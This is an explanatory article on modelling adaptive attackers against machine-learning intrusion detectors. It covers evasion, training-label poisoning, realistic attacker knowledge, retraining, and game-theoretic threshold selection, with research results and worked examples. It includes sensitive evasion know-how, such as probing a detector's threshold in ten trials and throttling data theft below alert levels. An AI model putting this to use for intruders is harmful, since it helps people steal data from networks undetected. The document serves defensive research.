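# Modelling Adaptive Attackers Against Machine-Learning Intrusion Detectors, and Testing the Models Against Data

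## What is an adversary model, and why does a learned intrusion detector need one?

An intrusion detector is software that monitors a network or a computer and flags activity that is likely to be an attack. Some detectors compare activity with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. For a learned detector, an algorithm uses examples to fit a rule that separates malicious activity from ordinary activity, and the detector applies that rule to new activity. An adversary model is an explicit description of an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and costs, and of how the attacker chooses among actions. A learned detector needs one because its rule comes from past attacks, and future attackers can find out about the rule and change what they do.

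### Learning a detector from examples

A learned intrusion detector is trained on records, such as network connections, that are each labelled as an attack or as normal. Its designers turn each record into a list of numbers, called features, such as how long the connection lasted, how many bytes left the network, and how many logins failed beforehand. A learning algorithm uses these lists and labels to fit a function that scores new records, giving higher scores to those that look more like the attacks in the training data. The detector raises an alert when a record's score is above a set value, called the decision threshold, and otherwise lets the record pass.

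Two rates describe how well the detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal records that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm a security team with false alerts. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, 100 of them malicious, and the detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It will raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alert will find an attack about one time in a hundred.

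A common way to set the threshold is to minimise expected cost. Write π for the share of records that are attacks, D(t) and F(t) for the detection and false alarm rates at threshold t, and C_miss and C_false for the cost of a missed attack and of a false alarm. The defender then picks the t that minimises

π · C_miss · (1 − D(t)) + (1 − π) · C_false · F(t).

The weak point of this formula is D(t), which depends as much on the attackers as on the detector. D(t) is the fraction of attacks in some past sample that scored above t, and attackers who know or can guess t may be able to lower their attacks' scores.

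### Static and adaptive attackers

Standard learning methods assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, point out that security breaks this assumption, because adversaries generate part of the future data and adapt it to their own ends. The assumption often fails without an adversary too, because data drift slowly as habits and equipment change. Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, notes that researchers have built methods for coping with this. Such drift is unrelated to the detector, but an attacker deliberately shifts the data towards whatever the detector misses.

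Suppose a detector flags any computer that sends more than 500 megabytes out of the network in an hour, and an intruder wants to copy a 10,000-megabyte database. A static attacker sends everything at once, sets off the alert, and does the same on the next network. An adaptive attacker, one who changes behaviour in response to the detector, sends 400 megabytes an hour and finishes in 25 hours without an alert. Making an attack pass as normal while it still does its harm is called evasion. Retraining the detector on last month's fast thefts would not help it catch the slow one, and if the defender lowers the threshold to 300 megabytes, the adaptive attacker can slow down again.

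### The parts of an adversary model

To predict what such an attacker will do, a defender has to make several assumptions, including one about the attacker's goal. The intruder above wants a particular database, but other attackers have other goals, which Kegelmeyer classifies by their effect on the detector. In an evasion attack, the adversary wants a specific outcome for specific future inputs. In a confidence attack, the adversary wants the detector to look good on the training data but do badly in use, so that the defender deploys it without worry. In a quality attack, the adversary wants a useful detector to look bad on the training data, so that the defender discards it or wastes time improving it.

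Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the detector, which might be the exact threshold, the list of features, or only that one large transfer was caught. Abilities cover what the attacker can change. The intruder can slow the copying down but cannot shrink the database, and tampering with training labels requires access that most intruders lack. Costs include time, effort and the risk of exposure, which lasts longer for an intruder who spends 25 hours inside a network than for one who spends an hour. *Counter Adversarial Data Analytics (CADA)* (Kegelmeyer, 2014), a set of slides on a related project about data tampering, reported that tentative attacks can even help the defender, so an adversary must invest to be effective.

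The last part of the model is the rule of choice, by which the attacker picks one action from those that knowledge, ability and cost leave open. An experiment in Kegelmeyer's 2017 article shows how much this rule can matter. The detector was an ensemble of decision trees, many simple classifiers that vote, trained on 500 product-inspection records labelled "pass" or "fail". The simulated adversary could flip labels in the training data. When it flipped them at random, it had to corrupt nearly 200 of the 500 before accuracy on new data dropped noticeably. The tampering was obvious well before then, because cross-validation, in which the defender repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test, showed accuracy falling almost from the start.

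Kegelmeyer then changed only the order of the flips. The adversary grouped similar records into clusters and flipped every label in one cluster before moving to the next. With 100 flipped labels, accuracy on new data fell to about 60%, while the defender's cross-validation estimate remained about 90%. The adversary had the same access in both runs and could flip the same number of labels. A defender whose model described those abilities correctly but assumed random choice would have concluded that 100 bad labels were harmless. The experiment used inspection data and a simulated adversary, so the percentages do not carry over to network intrusions, but the large effect of the selection rule is reason enough to state that rule explicitly.

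### Choice as a game

Under the most common rule of choice, the attacker chooses the available action with the highest payoff. Suppose the stolen database is worth 10 units to the intruder, getting caught yields nothing, and each hour of copying subtracts 0.1 units for effort and exposure. An intruder who knows that the threshold is 500 megabytes an hour will copy at just under that speed, finish in about 20 hours and gain about 8 units. This is a best response, meaning the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. At a threshold of 100, the copying takes about 100 hours and the gain disappears. At any lower threshold, the best response is to leave the database alone. The defender cannot simply set the threshold at 50, because many ordinary users send more than 50 megabytes in an hour.

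The attacker's best choice depends on the defender's, and vice versa, so their interaction is a game in the mathematical sense. Yang and Zhu (2025), in an overview of cyber warfare, present game theory as a common framework for such interactions at every level from policy to technical implementation. Two solution concepts recur in work on intrusion detectors. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds, so the defender chooses the strategy that gives the best result after that response. The Stackelberg model suits a detector that stays in place for months while intruders probe it. Vorobeychik (2013), in *Cyber Games*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, warned that attackers "pay attention to what we are doing".

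### The Sandia project

Sandia, which works mainly for the US nuclear weapons agency, ran a three-year project, ending in fiscal 2016, to model adaptive attackers. Davis's project statement in *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* lists three shortcomings of learned detectors.

Critics object that most learned detectors are deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same input, which makes them easy to reverse engineer. An intruder who can test the 500-megabyte detector safely, and who starts out knowing only that the threshold lies between 0 and 1,000, can halve the remaining range with each trial and locate the threshold to within one megabyte in ten trials. Lisy and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, describe how a fixed threshold lets a rational attacker deliver attacks just below it. They study drawing the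 threshold at random instead, in a game that penalizes the defender for both false alarms and missed attacks. Vorobeychik and Li, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, extended the general theory of how attackers reverse engineer classifiers and linked the difficulty of that task to how efficiently the classifier can be learned.

Davis also objected that learning methods predict without prescribing what to do. Given a score, a security team must still decide whether to block the connection, pass it to an analyst or let it go. A team that can read 200 alerts a day cannot use the 10,098 in the earlier example unless they are ranked by what is at stake. The prediction problem does not include such operational costs and limits. The remaining shortcoming, which the threshold formula already showed, is that the methods do not model the attacker's response, so a sophisticated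 adversary can evade them.

As a remedy, Davis proposed an optimisation framework that would use the detector's predictions, the operational costs and a model of the attacker's reaction to compute the best moving target defence. Such a defence keeps changing so that whatever an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. According to the statement, a central difficulty was the attacker model, which had to be "tractable, yet realistic". To build it, the team planned to use game theory and to run experiments in which red-teamers, specialists who attack systems on behalf of their owners, would try to circumvent an intrusion detector. The team would learn a predictive model from what the red-teamers did. Finally, it would produce metrics to test whether an adversary model was consistent with available data.

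The public record contains much more about this plan than about its results. Sandia National Laboratories' *2015 LDRD Annual Report* (2015), which covers the laboratory's internal research fund, describes the project in its second year, and the *2016 LDRD Annual Report* (2016) describes it in its third and last. The two entries are almost identical. Both call the work "novel and risky", and the final-year entry still describes the metrics in the future tense. The entries are short, but that only partly explains why they include so little about results, because the 2016 entry for another Sandia project on moving target defence, also in its last year, does describe what that team built.

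The final report, *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* by Davis, Dunlavy and colleagues, followed in October 2016. In the abstract, they describe their main conceptual contribution as separating prediction, which machine learning handles, from the choice of operational decisions, which an optimisation handles using a model of the adversary's response. They also list models of attacker and defender, optimisation models, and user studies "to measure the impact of the modeling approaches in realistic settings". That purpose differs from the planned one, which was to learn an attacker model from red-teamers' behaviour. The abstract gives no figures and does not mention the consistency metrics, so the project is more useful as a statement of the problem than as evidence that anyone had solved it.

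Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, one of the report's authors, has published some details of the optimisation elsewhere. Like the report, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2015) separates learning from operational decisions and criticises earlier work for neglecting operational constraints and relying on deterministic decisions. It also shows how quickly the computation becomes unmanageable.

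### Realism, tractability and agreement with data

The Sandia statement contains three requirements for an adversary model. Realism means that the modelled attacker has the knowledge, abilities and motives of attackers who could exist. Tractability means that a defender can compute a response to the model in the time available. Agreement with data means that recorded attacks match what the model implies, which needs a stated test. Improving a model on one requirement tends to make it worse on another.

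Making an adversary model more realistic can make it less tractable. A detector with only 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible inputs. A defender who wants to randomise must in principle choose a probability of raising an alert for each one, while allowing for every switch the attacker might make from one input to another. Li and Vorobeychik describe the resulting problem as an "intractably large linear program". They made it manageable by approximating the decision function in a compact form and adding constraints a few at a time, using the adversary's computed best response to select them. The method yields near-optimal decisions against an attacker who finds the best response. A hurried or misinformed intruder may not find it, and modelling haste and error usually requires more computation and more quantities to estimate.

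A more realistic model can also have a weaker attacker. At a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a speaker named Lee suggested that operational constraints may limit what an adversary can do. A model without those limits may be simple to solve but lead the defender to guard against attacks that nobody can carry out. Kegelmeyer's 2014 slides end with a related question, whether label tampering is realistic and has any precedent.

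Data could settle some of these doubts, but richer models need more of it, and data is scarcest where the defender most needs it. Logs identify only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a successful evasion is by definition one that the detector missed. Even a complete log may fit more than one model. Suppose investigators later discover the 25-hour theft and see that the intruder copied at a steady 400 megabytes an hour. In one model, the intruder knew roughly where the threshold was and was being cautious. In another, the intruder had never heard of the detector and had a slow connection. Both models fit the log perfectly, but they predict different results if the defender lowers the threshold to 300. The cautious intruder would slow down and escape again, while the one with the slow connection would carry on at 400 and get caught.

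## What can a real attacker know and change?

The cautious intruder in the last example needed a rough idea of the detector's threshold and a way to slow down the copying. Researchers building an adversary model have to decide whether real intruders have such knowledge and abilities before they can calculate what an intruder would choose. They list everything an intruder might know or control and ask how the intruder could plausibly get it.

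### Five kinds of power over a detector

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) examines what an attacker can know and change when facing a network detector that uses machine learning. It assumes that the attacker already controls at least one computer inside the monitored network and wants to stay there unnoticed. It considers five things the attacker might have power over: the training data, the features, the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the depth at which the attacker can alter traffic.

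An attacker who can read the training data can train a similar detector and study it. One who can write to the data can plant misleading examples, as the simulated adversary did in Kegelmeyer's label-flipping experiment. Apruzzese and colleagues consider both kinds of access unlikely. An organisation that builds its own detector normally keeps the data on a restricted machine, and a commercial supplier keeps it on its own network. If the organisation retrains the detector regularly, the attacker's traffic may end up in the next training set, but an attacker who cannot read that set cannot tell whether it did.

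The trained model is similarly hard to learn about, because few accounts and devices can reach the machine that runs it. An intruder who took over that machine would have little use for subtle evasion, since the whole defence would already have failed. An attacker could much more plausibly know some of the features. Network detectors all use packets or summaries of packets, and their feature lists overlap, so an expert can guess that duration and byte counts matter. The complete list is harder to learn. Even stolen training data may not reveal it, because designers often compute some features just before use.

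An attack can be modelled as a feature-space attack, in which the attacker changes the detector's numerical inputs directly, or as a realizable attack, in which the attacker changes the traffic from which the detector computes those inputs. An ordinary intruder can do only the second, because changing the inputs directly would mean taking over the component that computes them.

Apruzzese and colleagues judge that the most realistic attacker alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to training data. Someone of average skill could do this cheaply. Attacks that also need feedback become feasible mainly when the target uses a commercial product that the attacker can buy and study, and even then the target's settings may differ from those of the attacker's copy. They call it unrealistic to assume access to the training data, the model or the full feature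 list of an in-house detector, because the attacker would first have to break into the systems that hold them. They rank attacks on a supplier's training data or model, and attacks that work only in feature space, as the least realistic.

Their survey of attacks published up to March 2021 found few that altered real traffic. In one that did, Aiken and Scott-Hayward's attacker knew only some of the features but still cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. Pan Li and colleagues reduced accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, but their attacker knew every feature and could read the whole training set and add to it. A defender who ranked the two attacks by damage alone would prepare for the less likely one first. The feasibility ranking is based on reasoning about how organisations run detectors, not on a count of real intrusions.

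### Why flow features move together

Many network detectors work on flow records, each of which summarises one whole communication between two computers. Suppose the intruder's copying produces a record with 300,000 packets, 400 million bytes and a duration of 3,600 seconds. Write n for the packet count, b for the byte count and d for the duration. A detector may also use features computed from these:

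- mean packet size, b/n, here about 1,333 bytes
- byte rate, b/d, here about 111,000 bytes a second
- mean gap between packets, d/(n − 1), here about 0.012 seconds

The record now has six features, but an attacker can set at most three of them independently. A feature-space attack that treats all six as independent might cut the packet count to 3,000 and leave the rest unchanged. The record would then imply packets of about 133,000 bytes each, but a packet cannot exceed about 64 kilobytes. Its listed mean packet size would also contradict its totals.

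The attacker's purpose adds further limits. Transferring 400 million bytes of stolen data requires sending at least that many bytes, in at least about 6,100 packets even at the maximum packet size, and takes at least as long as the connection's top speed allows. The attacker can split the data into more packets, but each extra packet adds a header, which raises the byte count. Some flow collectors cap the duration of a record, so a longer transfer may appear as several records.

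Attackers can barely change other features. A flag is either 0 or 1, and a protocol number has to belong to a real protocol. When an intruder attacks someone else's server, the size and timing of the replies depend largely on that server. An intruder who copies data out to their own machine controls both ends, so which features are fixed depends on the attack as well as the detector. Researchers call a feature conserved if changing it would stop the attack from working.

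### From changed features to a working attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put these limits into a general form. Let z be the original attack, such as a program or a stretch of traffic, and let φ be the function that turns it into features, so that x = φ(z). The attacker applies a sequence of changes T to the real object. If the attacker was aiming for a feature change δ, the detector receives

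φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η collects the side effects, meaning the feature changes that come along because the altered object has to work. The extra header bytes in the example above belong to η. The attacker looks for a T that makes the detector classify the result as normal, subject to four families of constraint.

*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make, for example adding packets but not removing those that carry the data. *Preserved function* means that the altered attack still does its harm. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass. A flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server would fail such a test if the modelled change made it too slow to do so. *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives any processing the defender applies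 before detection, such as discarding malformed packets or stripping unused code. *Plausibility* means that the result looks ordinary to a person who inspects it, which often takes human judgement to check.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a realizable attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the feature constraints that the real-world limits imply. To guarantee the converse, the attacker must also know real transformations that can produce any permitted change in the features. This condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but generally not for software or traffic. A successful feature-space attack is therefore a reason to look for a realizable one, but its success rate is not an estimate of how often that search would succeed.

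A failed feature-space attack is evidence that a detector is robust only if the modeller has not limited the attacker too tightly. Many evaluations let each feature change only slightly, a convention that comes from images, where people cannot see small changes. But a patient intruder can make a transfer take ten times as long. A small limit rules that out while still allowing small changes that produce an impossible packet count, so the modelled attacker can be both weaker and stronger than a real one.

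Evasion is still possible under these constraints. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically added working code from harmless apps to malicious ones, and the altered apps evaded both a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of it. Each altered app took minutes to produce on average. The attack satisfied the constraints on what an attacker can change, but it assumed perfect knowledge of the classifier, which is unrealistic by the standards of the 2021 analysis of network detectors.

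### Limited queries and silent detectors

The intruder who found the 500-megabyte threshold in ten trials could see whether each transfer raised an alert. Most network detectors do not give an intruder this feedback, because they send alerts to a console that only the security staff can read. Without it, the ten-trial search does not work, and the intruder has to wait for the defenders to react and then guess which transfer prompted the reaction.

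Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions. The detector may be linked to a system that blocks traffic automatically, so the intruder can see which connections fail. The intruder may gain access to the detector's logs, which they think unlikely. Or the intruder may buy the same product and experiment in private, which takes money, knowledge of which product the target uses, and a reasonable copy of the target's network.

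Even when feedback is available, each trial can expose the intruder. In the ten-trial search, about half the transfers will exceed the threshold, so the intruder should expect around five alerts. If analysts have an independent 20% chance of investigating each alert, the chance that they ignore all five is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Spreading the trials over several weeks makes them less conspicuous but gives defenders more time to find the intruder. A realistic model therefore limits the number of queries or subtracts a penalty from the attacker's payoff for each one.

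A small number of queries may still be enough to evade a detector. An automated attack by Wu and colleagues evaded a botnet detector in almost 80% of cases after only dozens of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues, who discuss the attack, think that is few enough to escape manual investigation. They contrast network detectors with the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which Liang and colleagues reverse engineered in 2016. That filter ran on the user's own computer, so Liang and colleagues could test as many pages as they liked, and they lowered one malicious page's score from 0.99 to 0.45.

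A detector that sends the attacker no reply may still leak information. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) model an attacker who infers the detector's behaviour from response times, packet delays and resource use. Their proposed defence slightly distorts selected traffic features to make those signals misleading. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) examine an attack of this type by the same three researchers. They doubt that it is dependable, because such signals also vary with network load and hardware, and collecting enough of them requires access over a long period. On either view, a model of the attacker should include noisy feedback, and the amount of noise should be left open until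 someone measures it.

### Attacks prepared against an earlier model

Knowledge of a detector can also go out of date. When an organisation retrains its detector to keep up with changing traffic, it moves the boundary that an attacker has been studying. elShehaby and Matrawy tested how much this matters on a public dataset from 2018 that is divided by day. They built two neural networks of different designs and a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that here separates attacks from normal traffic with a flat boundary. For each day in the dataset, they retrained all three on a random sample of records from that day and the days before.

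The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the model on the first day. It computed the model's gradients, which show how small changes in each input would affect the output, and used them to alter the test records. elShehaby and Matrawy ran attacks based on those gradients against that day's model and the models from one and two days later, which had been retrained on data with no altered records. They tried three standard gradient methods, and the table gives the results for one of them, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps.

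| Detector | Measure | Before attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| | Detection rate | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | Detection rate | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
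| | Detection rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The support vector machine went from catching every attack to catching none, but one round of retraining fully restored its detection rate. The fully connected network recovered less well. It still missed about 14% of the attacks two days later, though it had missed none before the attacker altered them.

The convolutional network's accuracy is a poor measure of how often attacks evade it, because elShehaby and Matrawy altered every record in the test set, including other people's normal traffic, which a real intruder cannot rewrite. The network's detection rate never fell below 92%, and the figures imply that most of the lost accuracy came from false alarms on about three-quarters of the normal records.

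The experiment deliberately combined the strongest attacker knowledge with the simplest kind of retraining, on the reasoning that if retraining helped here, it should help against weaker attackers too. But the simulated attacker is strong in only one respect, because it never reads the model again after retraining, which a real attacker might be able to do. The experiment also covers only three days of one dataset, in which other researchers have found errors in the features and labels. The results don't separate the effect of new data from that of refitting the model, which might have moved the decision boundary by itself.

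elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that an update can leave an attack working or even create a new weakness. They also expect retraining to do little against blind changes, such as random padding, which use no knowledge of the model. Blind changes are unreliable for other reasons, and can make malicious traffic easier to detect. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, treat it as an open problem whether such changes do more or less harm to a detector that drift has already weakened. A later study of Android malware, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), still describes the interaction between drift and evasion as poorly understood, because most evaluations hold the data distribution fixed. A modeller can reasonably assume that an attacker's knowledge loses value with each retraining, but has little basis for choosing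 a rate.

### How recent evaluations treat these limits

Evaluations published in 2026 differ widely in how many of these constraints they apply. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, apply few. They compared a random forest, a kind of decision-tree ensemble, with two neural networks. Under the smallest change they tested, the forest's accuracy fell by 73 percentage points from 99.98%, while one of the neural networks kept 95.5%. They recommend that type of network to practitioners, but say that their changes may not correspond to any real flow. Their 30 features include a flow identifier, a protocol code and the number of packets sent in reply, and their attack can shift all of them. Part of the forest's drop in accuracy may come from records that no network could produce, so the ranking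 of the detectors could change if the attacker had to send real traffic.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) also lets the attacker change every feature and see the detector's output probabilities when building a substitute model. The paper states that its results measure the model's vulnerability and do not show that the altered records could occur as real traffic. As a control, it uses random noise with the same maximum size as the deliberate change. Against one model on a standard intrusion dataset, the deliberate change did 35 percentage points more damage than noise at the smallest size limit, but less than one point more at the largest. The same control could test elShehaby and Matrawy's suggestion that a carefully prepared attack on a constantly retrained detector is comparable to random noise.

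Other work restricts the attacker more. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) limits changes to 42 features that a sender can influence and states its budgets in ordinary units, so a network engineer can judge them. The smallest budget allows a typical feature to be multiplied by about 1.18, the largest one treated as realistic allows it to be roughly doubled, and a bigger one is used only as a stress test. However, restricting which features can change does not by itself keep the byte rate equal to bytes divided by duration.

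*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) divides features into those the attacker controls directly, those the attacker can influence by repeating behaviour over many flows, and those set by the remote computer or the network. The modelled attacker changes only the directly controlled features, and a further step can recompute totals and averages that depend on them. The paper describes the method as a feature-space stress test and does not claim that an attacker could produce every resulting record by editing packets. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, instead define the attacker's changes at the level of the host, the computer taking part in the communication.

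elShehaby and Matrawy looked specifically for practical attacks in papers published since 2022. They singled out three approaches that alter real traffic without inside knowledge of the model, and found a weakness in each. Two are the blind changes and the indirect signals already described. In the third, by Debicha and colleagues, the attacker trains a substitute detector and hopes that whatever fools it will fool the real one. That attacker never queries the target, but according to elShehaby and Matrawy it has half of the target's training data, which an intruder could hardly collect by listening to traffic.

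### What attackers in the field do

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that attackers rarely need such methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by researchers from universities and companies including Meta, compares research on attacks against machine learning with practice. It reports "abundant real-world evidence" that actual attackers use simple tactics to subvert learned systems. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, Apruzzese and colleagues found no real attacker who computed gradients. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) offers one reason for the gap between research and practice, which is that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in use it is one part of a larger system. An attacker may therefore find it easier to bypass the model than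 to fool it.

This evidence covers learned systems in general, not just network detectors, and like attack logs, it probably understates successful evasion. A simple attacker can also adapt, as the cautious intruder who copies at 400 megabytes an hour does without computing gradients.

Attackers may also use simple tactics because they are enough, which would fit a model of attackers who avoid unnecessary work. In that case, their past behaviour reflects what has worked so far. A defender who removed the harder attacks from the model entirely could be unprepared if attackers switched to them once the easy ones were blocked.

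## How does a game make the attacker's choice computable?

An attacker's knowledge and ability limit which attacks are feasible, but the attacker still has to choose among them. If an intruder can copy data at either 400 or 4,000 megabytes an hour, the better speed depends on which traffic the detector flags. A Nash equilibrium gives the intruder and the defender strategies that are best responses to each other. If the payoffs have a suitable structure, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly, even when the number of possible detectors is enormous.

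### The classification game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) sets out such a game. The defender receives a record v, which is a list of features. With probability π the record comes from an attacker, and otherwise it comes from an ordinary user. Ordinary users' records follow a fixed distribution, in which N(v) is the share that look like v. The attacker chooses v, and the defender chooses a classifier, which is a rule that labels every possible record as an attack or as normal. They choose at the same time, and both know N and all the payoffs.

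An attacker who sends v earns R(v) if the defender does not flag it and R(v) − C_det if the defender does. R(v) is the reward, which the attacker keeps even when caught. C_det is the cost of detection, such as the profit from later attacks that exposure makes impossible. The defender loses what the attacker gains, so each detection is worth C_det to the defender, and each false alarm costs C_false. If q(v) is the probability that the defender flags v, the defender's expected loss per record is

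π · [R(v) − C_det · q(v)] + (1 − π) · C_false · Σ N(w) · q(w),

where the sum runs over all possible records w.

Since attackers keep the reward, the game suits situations where detection comes after some harm. Dritsoula and colleagues give the example of a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it. An intruder who copies files for an hour before an analyst reads the alert is in a similar position. The game does not suit a spam filter, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing.

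### A worked example

Suppose an attacker earns 2 from a low-rate attack and 5 from a high-rate attack, and loses 4 if detected. One record in five comes from an attacker. Of the normal records, 10% look like high-rate attacks, 40% look like low-rate attacks, and the other half look like neither and would earn an attacker nothing. The defender gains 4 for each detected attack and loses 4 for each false alarm.

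If the defender never flags anything, attackers choose the high rate and earn 5. If the defender always flags high-rate traffic, a high-rate attack earns only 1, so attackers switch to the low rate and earn 2. The flags then catch only ordinary users, so the defender would do better to drop them, and attackers would go back to the high rate. Flagging low-rate traffic would not help either, because even if every attacker used the low rate, the defender would gain 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per record and lose 0.8 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.28 to false alarms.

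No pair of fixed choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is mixed, which means that the players choose at random with particular probabilities. Attackers will use both rates only if both pay the same, so the probability q of flagging high-rate traffic must satisfy

5 − 4q = 2, which gives q = 0.75.

The defender will flag some high-rate traffic but not all of it only if flagging exactly breaks even. If a is the share of attackers who choose the high rate, then

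0.2 × a × 4 = 0.8 × 0.1 × 4, which gives a = 0.4.

The other 60% of attackers use the low rate. If the defender flagged low-rate traffic, it would now gain 0.2 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.48 and still lose 1.28, so it does not flag that traffic. The table compares this strategy with fixed rules, assuming that attackers choose their best response to each.

| Defender's rule | Attackers' best response | Attacker's payoff | Defender's loss per record |
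|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | High rate | 5 | 1.00 |
| Always flag high-rate traffic | Low rate | 2 | 0.72 |
| Always flag both | High rate | 1 | 1.80 |
| Flag 75% of high-rate traffic | Either | 2 | 0.64 |

Attackers earn 2 whether the defender flags all high-rate traffic or a random three-quarters of it, because flagging 75% already makes the high-rate attack no better than the low-rate one. The random rule is better for the defender only because it causes fewer false alarms.

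Each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs. If the defender's loss from each false alarm doubled, the defender would still flag 75% of high-rate traffic, but the share of attackers using the high rate would rise from 40% to 80%. The 40% can describe a population in which each attacker sticks to one rate, so no attacker has to choose at random.

With some payoffs, each player chooses a single action instead of mixing. If a high-rate attack were worth 7, the attacker would still gain 3 when detection was certain, so every attacker would choose it and the defender would always flag it. Dritsoula and colleagues found the same in their larger numerical example, where attackers accept detection once the reward is large enough compared with the penalty for being detected.

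### Why thresholds are enough

With n possible records there are 2ⁿ classifiers. The example has three kinds of record and eight classifiers, but the earlier detector with 30 yes-or-no features has 2 to the power of about a billion. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only threshold rules on the attacker's reward, which flag v whenever R(v) is at least some value t. There are at most n + 1 of these rules.

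The proof starts from the fact that payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the flagging probabilities q(v), so any two ways of mixing classifiers that produce the same q give the same payoffs.

It then shows that in equilibrium q(v) never falls as R(v) rises, provided that every kind of record sometimes occurs in normal traffic. If attackers never send v, flagging it produces only false alarms, so q(v) is zero. If attackers send both v and w, the two must pay equally:

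R(v) − C_det · q(v) = R(w) − C_det · q(w).

The more rewarding record must therefore have the higher chance of a flag.

A defender can draw a threshold at random to produce any q that rises with the reward. The probability of drawing a particular threshold is how much q rises at that reward. Across most of the range, this is the gap between that reward and the next lower one, divided by C_det. In the example it is (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75, so the defender sets the threshold at 5 three times out of four and flags nothing the rest of the time.

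There is a matching formula for attackers. For any record that the defender flags sometimes but not always, the share of attackers who send it is

a(v) = (1 − π)/π · C_false/C_det · N(v),

which gives 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the high-rate attack. Attackers imitate normal traffic in proportion to how common it is, but only among the attacks that pay best.

A rule of this kind can be quite different from one that a standard algorithm learns. Logistic regression, for example, separates attacks from normal records with a flat boundary, regardless of what the attackers want. But if an intruder's reward is the copying speed multiplied by the duration, the best boundary follows curves along which that product is constant. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that a flat boundary is then suboptimal, however well the defender trains it.

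### Finding the equilibrium

Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard for games in general. This game is easier because it has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Adding the defender's false-alarm penalty to the attacker's payoff makes the two payoffs sum to zero. The attacker's best responses stay the same because the attacker's choice doesn't affect that penalty. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, solves zero-sum games in time polynomial in their size.

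Dritsoula and colleagues also give a more direct algorithm. Their formulas determine almost all the probabilities once the defender knows the lowest reward worth flagging, so the algorithm tries each candidate for that reward and keeps the best. Its running time depends on the number of distinct rewards, which may be much smaller than the number of attacks. For example, an attacker who can hit one of three servers or none in each of ten time slots has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. If the reward depends only on how often the attacker hits each server, there are at most 286 distinct rewards.

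Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, reduce the search to a single number G, the payoff that the defender is prepared to let the attacker have. The cheapest way of holding attackers to G is to flag each record with probability

q(v) = (R(v) − G)/C_det,

or zero if that is negative. In the example, lowering G from 5 to 2 means flagging more high-rate traffic, and the defender's loss falls from 1.00 to 0.64. Lowering G any further means flagging low-rate traffic as well, and the loss climbs back to 0.84 at G = 1. The best G is therefore 2.

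Roussillon and Loiseau apply this method to more general payoffs. They think it unreasonable, in cases such as bank fraud, to assume that a detected attacker keeps the reward and takes a fixed penalty, so they let the payoffs with and without detection be any two functions of the record. The defender may also be unsure which of several types of attacker it faces, and then needs one G for each type. To avoid listing every possible record, Roussillon and Loiseau estimate the best G from a labelled sample, so the computation grows with the sample size rather than the number of possible records.

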